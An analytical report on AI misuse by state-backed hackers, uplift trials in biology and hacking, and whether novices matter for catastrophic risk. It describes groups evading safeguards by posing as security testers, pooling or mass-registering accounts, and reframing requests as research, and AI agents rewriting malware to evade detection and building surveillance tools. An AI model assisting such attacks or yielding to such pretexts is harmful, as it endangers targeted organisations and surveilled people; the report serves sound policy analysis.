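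People who buy finished tools don't need an AI model, so refusals and account bans affect them only by slowing down the seller, who is usually more skilled and better able to switch to an open model. The buyer still has to choose a victim, get the program onto the victim's machines and collect the money. JadePuffer's operator had an agent that could do most of the technical work, but still lost the only key on the first attempt.

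## What incident reports show about state-backed groups

Governments can hire engineers and buy processors to run open models, and many Chinese state-backed groups use one, DeepSeek. But other state-backed groups, some also Chinese, have lied, hidden their location or pooled accounts to keep using Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. They would have had little reason to do that if an open model had served them equally well.

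### Chinese groups and DeepSeek

The main evidence of switching comes from TeamT5, the Taiwanese security company that considers Kimi K3 too expensive for hackers. In August 2026 it told Bloomberg that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and to develop malware. The story, which NDTV carries as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, includes no totals or comparison period, so the rise could be from four attacks to nine or from 400 to 900. The groups may also have hired more people, or TeamT5 may have become better at spotting them.

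The direction of the change is easier to believe because TrendAI's *How APTs Are Weaponizing Trust in the Age of AI* (2026) also found that state-aligned groups used AI in more stages of their attacks in the first half of the year. China-aligned groups used it to improve exploits and build malware. TeamT5 has scripts and logs that show government-affiliated hackers using DeepSeek throughout their operations. Grimfengxi used it to write exploit code, and Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third group, Huapi, used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used.

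Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, told Bloomberg that hackers choose DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has weak safeguards. It is also cheap to run and easy to customise. The lone professional in Zhuhai also chose DeepSeek.

Much of this work is routine, and hackers used scripts to collect addresses and map domains long before they had language models. A model that saves them a few hours on each target lets them attack more targets without learning anything new. This would reconcile TeamT5's claim with what OpenAI found a year earlier. OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts linked to two Chinese hacking groups. The users edited scripts, asked for a program to guess passwords on file servers, and looked up American satellite communications and special forces. OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave them abilities they could not have got from public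 sources. OpenAI benefits from that conclusion, which dates from June 2025, before AI agents were carrying out large parts of real attacks. The finding also doesn't cover how much more the users got done.

TeamT5 did not say whether the groups ran DeepSeek's published weights themselves or used the company's service. This distinction matters because, as Anthropic reported in September 2026, DeepSeek had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers to train its own models. DeepSeek selected customers who reached it through programming tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, including engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau. Moonshot did much the same to Kimi users, one of whom probably had ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and wanted to know whether a person under camera surveillance was behaving abnormally.

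A hacking group that used DeepSeek's service through such a tool may therefore have received Claude's answers without knowing it, so a log that names DeepSeek does not prove that an open model produced the answers. Anthropic does not report that any of TeamT5's groups received Claude's answers this way, and a group that ran its own copy of DeepSeek's model could not have.

### Groups that went on using American models

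Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed that a group was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". Claude surveyed the targets, wrote exploit code and sorted the stolen data with limited human help. The Express Tribune reports that the attackers breached a few of the targets and that Beijing denied involvement.

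Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, calls the group's approach error-prone and noisy, but sometimes successful. The group had a good reason to want Claude for it, because the open models of that period were, by UK AISI's measure, six to ten months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and open models have tended to fail at long attacks without human help.

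Slime22, another group that TeamT5 follows, used Claude Code against a Taiwanese technology company. It broke into the company's systems and set up Kali, a standard collection of hacking tools. It then asked Claude to use the tools to move from one machine to the next. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as an engineer testing the company's security.

A third case involves a supplier, a Chinese startup with about ten employees that makes hacking tools and sells them for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000). Researchers found a public shared drive with thousands of screenshots of the company's daily work, some from as recently as February 2026. The security firm CyCraft told Bloomberg that the company had used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. The hackers had copied an employee's Signal messages from a compromised computer and wanted help building a module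 to decrypt them.

The startup had at least four hacking groups as customers. One group's activity overlaps with that of Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. If the decryption module went into the software for sale, all four groups could benefit from ChatGPT's help without opening an account. OpenAI could ban the startup but would have no way to find the startup's customers among its own users.

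Other groups have found ways to limit the effect of account bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes UNC5673, a China-linked group that targets governments in South and Southeast Asia and uses free relay software to pool several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Another group, UNC6201, tried out a script that registers premium accounts, passes the text-message check and immediately cancels the subscription. A group with many such accounts loses little when a provider closes one.

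### What the extra effort shows

Anyone could download DeepSeek for free and run their own copy without being banned. Groups that still worked to access Claude or ChatGPT presumably thought those models were better for at least some tasks. Li similarly describes Western models as "highly sought-after" but harder to get past.

The inference has limits, because some of the effort was slight. Slime22's cover story may have taken a few sentences to type. Groups may also have wanted Claude Code because it was a finished tool they already knew how to use. The preference may be fading, too. The state-backed groups in Anthropic's 2026 report used the same weaker Claude models as the criminals, and open models have since caught up with some of those models.

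Restrictions slowed these groups down, and using a restricted service also exposed them. When Anthropic investigated a Russian espionage campaign, it learned one operator's online handle, the names of the group's malware and more than 20 of the organisations the group was targeting, and shared what it found with governments and other companies. If the group had run DeepSeek on its own servers, Anthropic would have seen none of this. A spy agency has more to lose from exposure than a fraudster does, so it ought to move to self-hosting sooner. The Russian group either thought Claude was worth the risk or didn't expect Anthropic to notice.

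### Building with Claude and running something else

Some state-backed users used closed and open models for different jobs. In the clearest example in Anthropic's 2026 report, a consultant in Mali, probably working independently in the capital, used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and can produce a dossier on any phone number without a court order.

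Claude did most of the software engineering, but the finished platform writes its dossiers using language models that run on the intelligence service's own premises. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's part in the design work, but the platform kept running. A national interception system is hard to design but only has to be designed once, after which a weaker model can handle the fairly easy work of summarising call records indefinitely.

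A Chinese military researcher similarly divided work between Claude and a self-hosted model. The researcher, whom Anthropic links to institutions including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. Midway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The software also connected to the self-hosted model on an internal network, where secret data could presumably be processed without Anthropic seeing it.

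In 2025, OpenAI found that some of the China-linked users it banned had asked ChatGPT for help installing models such as DeepSeek on their own machines. This was an early case of users turning to a restricted service to set up its replacement.

A ban hinders users like these most when the provider imposes it before their software works, because they then have to finish the software with a weaker model or by hand. If the ban comes later, as in Mali, they lose only the help with further improvements.

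### A hacking unit's budget and its state's

China can afford to run Kimi K3, so TeamT5's remark about the model seems odd at first. Renting the smallest practical set-up for a year costs about $620,000, or about 6% of the $10 million that RAND allows for one standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution.

The hackers themselves often have much less money than that. One sale by the ten-person startup would pay for about four to six weeks of the same rental, before salaries. Anthropic describes an even smaller group in Changsha, where the operators of a long espionage campaign included two undergraduates. They targeted roughly fifty organisations and had Claude search for flaws around the clock. In one month, Claude found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment. Anthropic does not say that the state directed the operators, although much of what they collected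 matched the state's intelligence priorities. Such a team can do sophisticated work but probably has no access to a military data centre.

Cost also matters to groups that use AI mainly to attack more targets. A thousand runs on UK AISI's 32-step test network would cost about $1,190 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and as much as $450,000 with Kimi K3. Kimi K3 gets further into the network, but that is of little use to a group that only wants a first survey of a thousand companies.

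The lack of Kimi K3 cases is only weak evidence that hackers avoid the model. Moonshot published the weights only in July, so TeamT5 had at most a few weeks to find a case. A group could also use the model through Moonshot's own service, without needing its own hardware.

### Russia, Iran, North Korea and Mali

Chinese companies develop DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, while none of the leading open models comes from Russia, Iran or North Korea. This makes little difference to whether a group can replace a restricted service, because an Iranian unit can download DeepSeek's weights as easily as a Chinese one. A domestic industry mainly adds conveniences, such as local hosting companies and engineers who know how to adapt the model.

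The most capable of the non-Chinese groups in the reports used Claude for nearly everything. According to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Anthropic says this Russian campaign is consistent with Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group's targets included Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until the products no longer recognised it. People mostly stepped in to adjust the instructions. The group already had its own malware, so it could presumably have continued by hand or with an open model, but more slowly.

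Other Russian uses are much less demanding. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that two malicious programs used against Ukrainian organisations contained harmless AI-written code, added to disguise them. In one program, this filler checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. A small open model could produce such filler.

Iranian users have to get around a national block before they can open a Claude account. Staff of three state propaganda bodies did so with virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers. Two units that Anthropic ties to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies held 16 accounts between them. One unit built a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times utility and harvested people's identities from social networks. Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it accepted many requests to write the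 surveillance software. Most of these tools require only ordinary programming, so a good open model could probably have written them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes simpler work by the Iranian group APT42, which used AI to look up official email addresses and research targets' business partners.

The North Korean group UNC2970 used Gemini to build profiles of valuable targets. Another North Korean group, APT45, sent an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check exploit code. Because a provider can easily notice so many similar requests, APT45 seems to have more to gain than most groups from running its own model.

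| State | Leading open models at home | Reported use of American services | Reported use of other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Kimi | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, through cover stories, relays and pooled accounts | DeepSeek in many operations; a self-hosted model on a military researcher's network |
| Russia | None | Claude, throughout an espionage campaign | DeepSeek's service, by an IT operator handling data from a defence agency |
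| Iran | None | Claude, through foreign phone numbers and private networks | None reported |
| North Korea | None | Gemini | None reported |
| Mali | None | Claude, to build a surveillance platform | Local models, to run it |

The contrast between China and the others may be less sharp than it looks in the table. Anthropic and Google see what people do with Claude and Gemini, while TeamT5 recovers material from hackers who attack Taiwan. A Russian unit that ran DeepSeek on its own machines would be unlikely to show up in any of their reports. Martin points out that Anthropic publishes no overall figures on misuse, so outsiders can't tell how common it is.

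The models that careful groups use are the hardest to identify. Uren recounts the security company Bitdefender's investigation of SilkParasite, a probably Chinese group that spies on Central Asian governments. The group had made seven families of remote-control malware, five of them previously undocumented. Two had the same overall design in different programming languages, as if an AI model had followed one specification twice. Bitdefender found signs of AI in the code, but they don't identify the model, and nobody outside the group knows whether it was open or closed. Uren considers this the first convincing case of a competent espionage group using AI in its routine work.

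### Options that only states have

A government that wants a stronger model than any it can download can pay to adapt an open model or train one from scratch. An intelligence agency could retrain a model on the scale that OpenAI's researchers assumed for gpt-oss, which nearly all criminals could not do. A Chinese agency would gain little by training a model from scratch while Chinese companies publish models only months behind the best.

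A government might also ask one of those companies for a model that isn't public. Moonshot, for example, trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro with the hacking material that is missing from the public version. There is no public evidence that any government has asked for that version.

State-backed groups could also steal a closed model's weights. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike linked Chinese hackers to more than 58% of state-sponsored attacks on technology companies and said they were after AI technology in particular. That figure covers all types of intrusion, and the *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed, public theft of a closed model's weights up to December 2025. A group that stole the weights would still need the hardware to run the model.

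Developers can copy a strong model without breaking in, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training a weaker model on the replies. This is called distillation. Companies do this rather than governments, but a state's hackers benefit if the companies publish the resulting model. Anthropic has accused seven Chinese laboratories of further campaigns to distil Claude since its first disclosure in February 2026. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has an interest in accusing them.

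Before it released GLM-5.3, Z.AI tried to extract the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Z.AI gave up. According to Anthropic, Z.AI's employees then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. Fable's safeguards therefore also limited what Z.AI could build into GLM-5.3, which anyone can now download. But Z.AI needed only one lenient supplier, and GLM-5.3 still came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

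## What controlled trials show about AI help for novices

Controlled trials can show how well an offender would have done without AI, which forum posts and incident reports can't. Researchers give two groups the same task, let one use the web and a model and the other only the web, and treat the difference in results as the uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to state which AI system they tested, on which outcome, for which people and compared with what. The published trials differ in most of these respects, so a large effect in one doesn't contradict a small effect in another.

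Keeping models away from novices can prevent a catastrophe only if the models would otherwise help novices do most of what it takes to cause one. The trials test part of that condition, mostly with closed models from 2025.

### Biology on paper

The largest gains come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a trial by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 could program and mostly did one long computing task each, with or without models. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

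Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets of tasks and slightly worse on the eighth, a virology design problem. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that problem, and they suspect this is why the models didn't help. If so, part of the improvement on the other sets came from finding the right source.

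Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a set of hard virology questions, novices with models scored 28%, experts scored 22%, and novices with only the web scored 5%. The experts could use any resource except AI and colleagues, but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models usually did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49% and the novices who used models scored 25%. Novices who said they were completely certain of their answers were right only about 45% of the time. A novice can do well on a written test by copying a good answer from a model, but many of these novices didn't.

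Nearly 90% of the participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use is stronger than this evidence supports, because the participants were answering test questions, which are probably less likely to trigger safeguards than requests for help with an attack.

### Biology at the bench

In early 2025, the AI model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recounts that nobody knew how far this would help a novice in a laboratory. The research group Active Site tested this in a trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The group randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either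 AI models and the web or the web alone. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that represent the steps of making a virus. The models had no safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests.

The main measure was whether participants succeeded in all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without models. Even that difference was not quite statistically significant overall, though it was among people who attended nearly every session.

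So few people finished that the main result is inconclusive. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so they tended to get further before failing. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this a positive trend.

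A real offender would face obstacles that the trial removed. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory with materials in stock, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks and couldn't ask another person for help, whereas a determined offender might have more time and an accomplice.

Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The trial makes an effect of that size unlikely for mid-2025 models.

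### Why the paper and bench results differ

The two biology trials used largely the same models, so the difference in their results must come mainly from the tasks and the people. Participants in the written trial could turn a correct sentence from a model into a correct answer, while those in the laboratory had to understand the sentence, choose the right materials and carry out the work by hand. Laboratory participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

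Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. Over the weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while participants without models grew more convinced that one would have helped. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices don't know what to ask and can't recognise a wrong answer, though they allow that novices with more practice using AI might do better.

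UK AISI's results are more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. This fits the large effect in the written trial. UK AISI also found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This conflicts with the more pessimistic reading of novices' performance in Active Site's trial, but it doesn't show how many would have succeeded without the model.

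Hong and colleagues note that the few other published studies of hands-on laboratory work were small pilots, short, or both. One of them, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), describes a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done bench work. It had at most ten participants, which is too few to support firm conclusions.

### Planning an attack

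Amazon tested planning, a broader skill than answering questions. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 people with minimal training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased Amazon model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. Some participants wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day, so the researchers could measure how much the model helped people improve a plan separately from how much it helped them start one.

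Amazon's threshold was a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale, and the model's help met it only for radiological weapons. In chemistry, the experts rated 69% of the model's instructions as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, but plans written with the model's help were technically no better than plans written with the web alone. The model's help made the least difference in biology. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

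Amazon trained the model further on the radiological problem and updated its content filter. When it repeated the test, the uplift had fallen below the threshold. Neither change would have been reliable if Amazon had published the weights.

### What developers report about experts

Developers describe some of their trials in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Few such trials come from companies that publish model weights. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu, which makes GLM. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons, and some of them used a version of Claude without safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found notable uplift, which contributed to its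 decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

Trained people seem to gain at least as much from a model as novices do on planning tasks. OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 included 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The model raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic reported a clearer result in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model's help and 0.37 with the internet alone, though none of their plans was fully workable.

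None of these trials tested trained scientists doing laboratory work. This is the most important gap for judging catastrophic risk, because trained scientists already have the manual skills whose lack held back Active Site's novices.

For the most capable actors, developers offer judgements instead of trials. According to Zhang's threat actor taxonomy, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It added that a clear answer might soon be "difficult or impossible" to get with current tests. Anthropic was admitting uncertainty, not reporting that it had found uplift. Still, it was selling Opus 4.6 to the public at the time, and its doubt concerned states, which are the actors most able to run an open model of similar strength.

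Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not surpass the company's most capable one. This comparison doesn't show how much either model would help a novice or an expert.

### Hacking

RAND ran the main hacking trial, commissioned by UK AISI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted three simulated attacks, and half of them could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technically trained people. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

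AI helped novices most with the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that the models taught or encouraged people enough to keep going. *Script Kiddie Uplift* reports a smaller human study in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at simple hacking tasks. Those with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. Both results resemble Active Site's, where novices with models also made more progress but did not finish much more often.

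Half of the RAND participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those participants needed at least three more tries to get an answer. Refusals therefore slowed novices down, but the trial didn't test how much more they would have achieved without refusals.

These results went out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge. The human participants had struggled for up to eight hours. Nobody defended the simulated targets, and the new test included no novices, though the researchers needed to do little beyond restarting stuck processes, which a novice could learn to do.

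Newer models and the switch from chatbots to agents both contributed to this jump. An agent carries out an attack itself, but a novice in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand.

### Skilled testers with a DeepSeek model

The trial closest to testing substitution used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 people with practical experience of security testing into 20 pairs of similar skill and let one member of each pair use the model through Claude Code. They chose this model partly because it seldom refused authorised security work. Everyone had eight hours to break into the same simulated company network.

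| | With the model | Without | The model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No, in one run |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 | – |

The model's fees were roughly $7.50 per participant, about 5% of what the researchers paid each one. So a cheap model that rarely refuses can greatly increase what experienced people get done. The trial can't show how much more participants would have achieved with the best closed model, because nobody used one.

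It does give direct evidence that a skilled person can make up for a model's weaknesses. Working alone, the model found many flaws in the outer part of the network but kept attacking one website without getting any further. One tester saw the same attack stall, directed the model to a different website and got into the internal network. Another tester didn't believe the model's report that no options were left, and also got in. A third accepted a similar report and stopped. Reviewers later rejected a quarter of the findings submitted by people using the model, often because the evidence didn't support them, so even experienced users passed on many of its mistakes.

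*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a hacking competition with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. The agents helped experienced teams a great deal, while less skilled teams got weaker results. The competition was not a randomised trial, and the data come from Hack The Box, the company that ran it, so this is weaker evidence than RAND's finding that novices gained more. Both findings can be right, because novices have more to gain on easy tasks, where a few hints are enough, while experts have more to gain on hard tasks, where someone has to direct the model.

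### How much of the uplift an open model would give

Nearly all these trials compare using a model with using web search. Someone turned away by a restricted service instead has to choose between an open model and whatever else is available. To measure how much the restriction hinders that person, researchers would have to give one group the best closed model and another group an open one, preferably with its safeguards removed. None of these trials did so. The human trial in the Beam assessment comes closest, but it tested whether a new model added anything to an existing open one.

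The next best evidence is whether open models have caught up with the closed ones that people used:

| Trial | Strongest models people used | Open models since then |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, biology on paper | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss was 1.2 points behind OpenAI's best closed model on a biology test in August 2025 |
| Hong and colleagues, biology at the bench | The same, with GPT-5 for the last two weeks | The same on paper; no comparison at the bench |
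| Aguirre and colleagues, hacking | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the newer Opus 4.5 on short tasks in the first half of 2026 |
| Sperisen and colleagues, hacking by agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 matched it on short tasks in June 2026; Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched the stronger Mythos 5 |

Open models caught up almost at once on written biology tasks. According to Zhang's taxonomy, DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models of the time did about as well as gpt-oss on the test in the table, which covers troubleshooting and practical laboratory knowledge. A novice who switched to one of them in August 2025 would probably have kept most of the uplift that o3 gave on written tasks. Novices had little uplift to lose in laboratory work, where Active Site's participants got only a modest benefit. The models those participants used had no safety classifiers, so the classifiers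 of mid-2025 can't have been what kept novices from making a virus.

In hacking, a lag of a few months between closed and open models can matter much more. Between August 2025 and April 2026, closed models went from giving novices a small advantage on the easiest attack to solving all of RAND's challenges by themselves. If the best open model was about five months behind at that point, a novice who depended on it may still have been unable to finish the harder attacks, which a paying Claude customer could finish in an hour. The Claude customer's advantage had probably disappeared by November, when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, although nobody has reported running RAND's challenges on an open model.

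## Whether low-skill actors matter for catastrophic risk

Whether keeping novices away from strong AI models lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on how likely novices collectively are to cause one, and how that compares with the risk from organised groups, states and skilled individuals working alone.

Some analysts hold that causing a catastrophe takes money, organisation and patience. Terrorist groups that had all three have tried to build weapons of mass destruction and mostly failed, so a person with none of them is unlikely to succeed just because a chatbot helps. If this argument is right, restrictions on novices mainly reduce fraud and petty hacking.

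The opposing argument is that there are so many novices that even a tiny chance of success for each could add up to a serious risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of this in his 2019 essay on the vulnerable world hypothesis. He argued that if a technology ever lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, someone will use it, whatever happens to them afterwards. Threats of retaliation do little to deter someone who expects to die, though they can deter a government, which has a country to lose.

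A lone attacker may also be more willing than a group to release a contagious disease. Righetti notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) that al-Qaida and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, whereas a lone attacker has fewer allies to endanger.

### The expected number of catastrophes

A short sum makes the disagreement exact. For each class of actor, multiply the number who would attempt a catastrophic attack in a given year by the chance that each one succeeds, then add up the classes:

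expected catastrophes per year = sum over all classes of (number who would try × each one's chance of success)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 novices try to cause a catastrophe each year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. Together they would cause an expected 0.01 catastrophes a year. Suppose 20 organised groups also try, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. They would cause an expected 0.02 a year, twice as many as the novices, who outnumber them 500 to one. If open access to strong models multiplied the novices' chance by ten and left the groups' chance unchanged, the novices' contribution would rise to 0.1, five times that of the groups. The total would rise from 0.03 to 0.12, or from one catastrophe every 33 years on average to one about every eight.

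The result depends on whose chances rise by the larger factor. If open models also multiplied the groups' chance by ten, the groups would contribute 0.2, which is still the larger amount. The result also depends on chances that nobody can measure directly, since no trial could detect a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000. The number of people who would try could also grow, because some who now regard an attack as hopeless might attempt one if it looked easier.

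*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this sum with a third factor, the harm that each success does. This factor matters when some successes do far more harm than others. A thousand small thefts might do as much total harm as one attack on a power grid, but only the attack is a catastrophe.

### What past attackers managed

Most attempts at mass killing support the resources argument. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo was worth between $0.5 billion and $2 billion. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, roughly twice what South Africa spent on its biological weapons programme. The sect tried several times to make biological agents, including anthrax, and failed. It also sprayed botulinum, a bacterial poison, without effect. It then turned to sarin and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo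 underground in 1995.

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) recounts that al-Qaida put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s and may have developed workable chemical devices, but never showed a serious ability to use them. It killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 with hijacked aircraft, in an attack that cost under $1 million and took far more organisation than scientific expertise.

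The anthrax letters of 2001 fit the resources argument less well. They killed five people in the United States, and the FBI's suspect was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher. If the FBI was right, one person with the right training and access succeeded with anthrax where a sect with $60 million had failed. In that case, skill mattered more than money or organisation, and an AI model might supply skill. But Ivins was a specialist with a professional laboratory, far from a novice. Anthrax also doesn't spread between people, which kept the death toll low.

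Larger counts show a smaller gap between individuals and groups than these famous cases suggest. Righetti uses a database of 581 attempts by violent non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Individuals succeeded in 21 of 82 attempts (26%), compared with 242 of 499 (48%) for everyone else. For biological agents the gap almost disappears, with individuals succeeding in 10 of 48 attempts (21%) and everyone else in 16 of 82 (20%).

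These figures are far from the thousandfold difference in the invented example, but they measure something much easier than causing a catastrophe. Obtaining a crude poison counts as a success, whereas no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. Failed attempts are also less likely to enter the records, and the individuals include experts.

Individuals are harder to catch in some ways. In one study that Righetti cites, an average of 1,900 days passed between lone attackers' first preparations and their arrest, compared with 370 days for terrorist groups. However, another study found that 26% of lone attackers had told someone their specific intentions.

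The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence for either argument. If the true rate were 0.03 a year, the rate before open access in the invented example, there would still be about a 41% chance of going 30 years without one.

### Terrorists and stripped models

Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, tracks plots and attacks in which someone used AI as an operational assistant. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, or about two per case. These cases show that violent people use AI tools, but not that the attacks would have failed without them. None of the cases was catastrophic in scale.

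The organisation also tested whether models would help with terrorism, grading nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each test was a single question with no jailbreak and no second attempt, so a persistent user would probably get more help. About a third of the responses gave real help beyond what a web search would return. Changing the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research raised the share of requests fulfilled from 17% to 42%. In 15% of cases, a model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it.

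Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest in this test. The difference between open and closed models was less clear than the difference between ordinary models and two with their safeguards removed, which fulfilled 89% and 100% of the requests.

Tech Against Terrorism argues that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware is close to an ideal terrorist technology, because it is cheap, simple to use, adaptable and hard to detect. The argument is partly a response to Glazzard and colleagues, who hold that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable, easily available tools to sophisticated ones, and cite the Provisional IRA's use of ordinary parking timers in its bombs. Glazzard and colleagues accept that AI makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but they find little evidence that it gives terrorists new abilities.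 They also expect that chemical and biological weapons will still require a great deal of skill.

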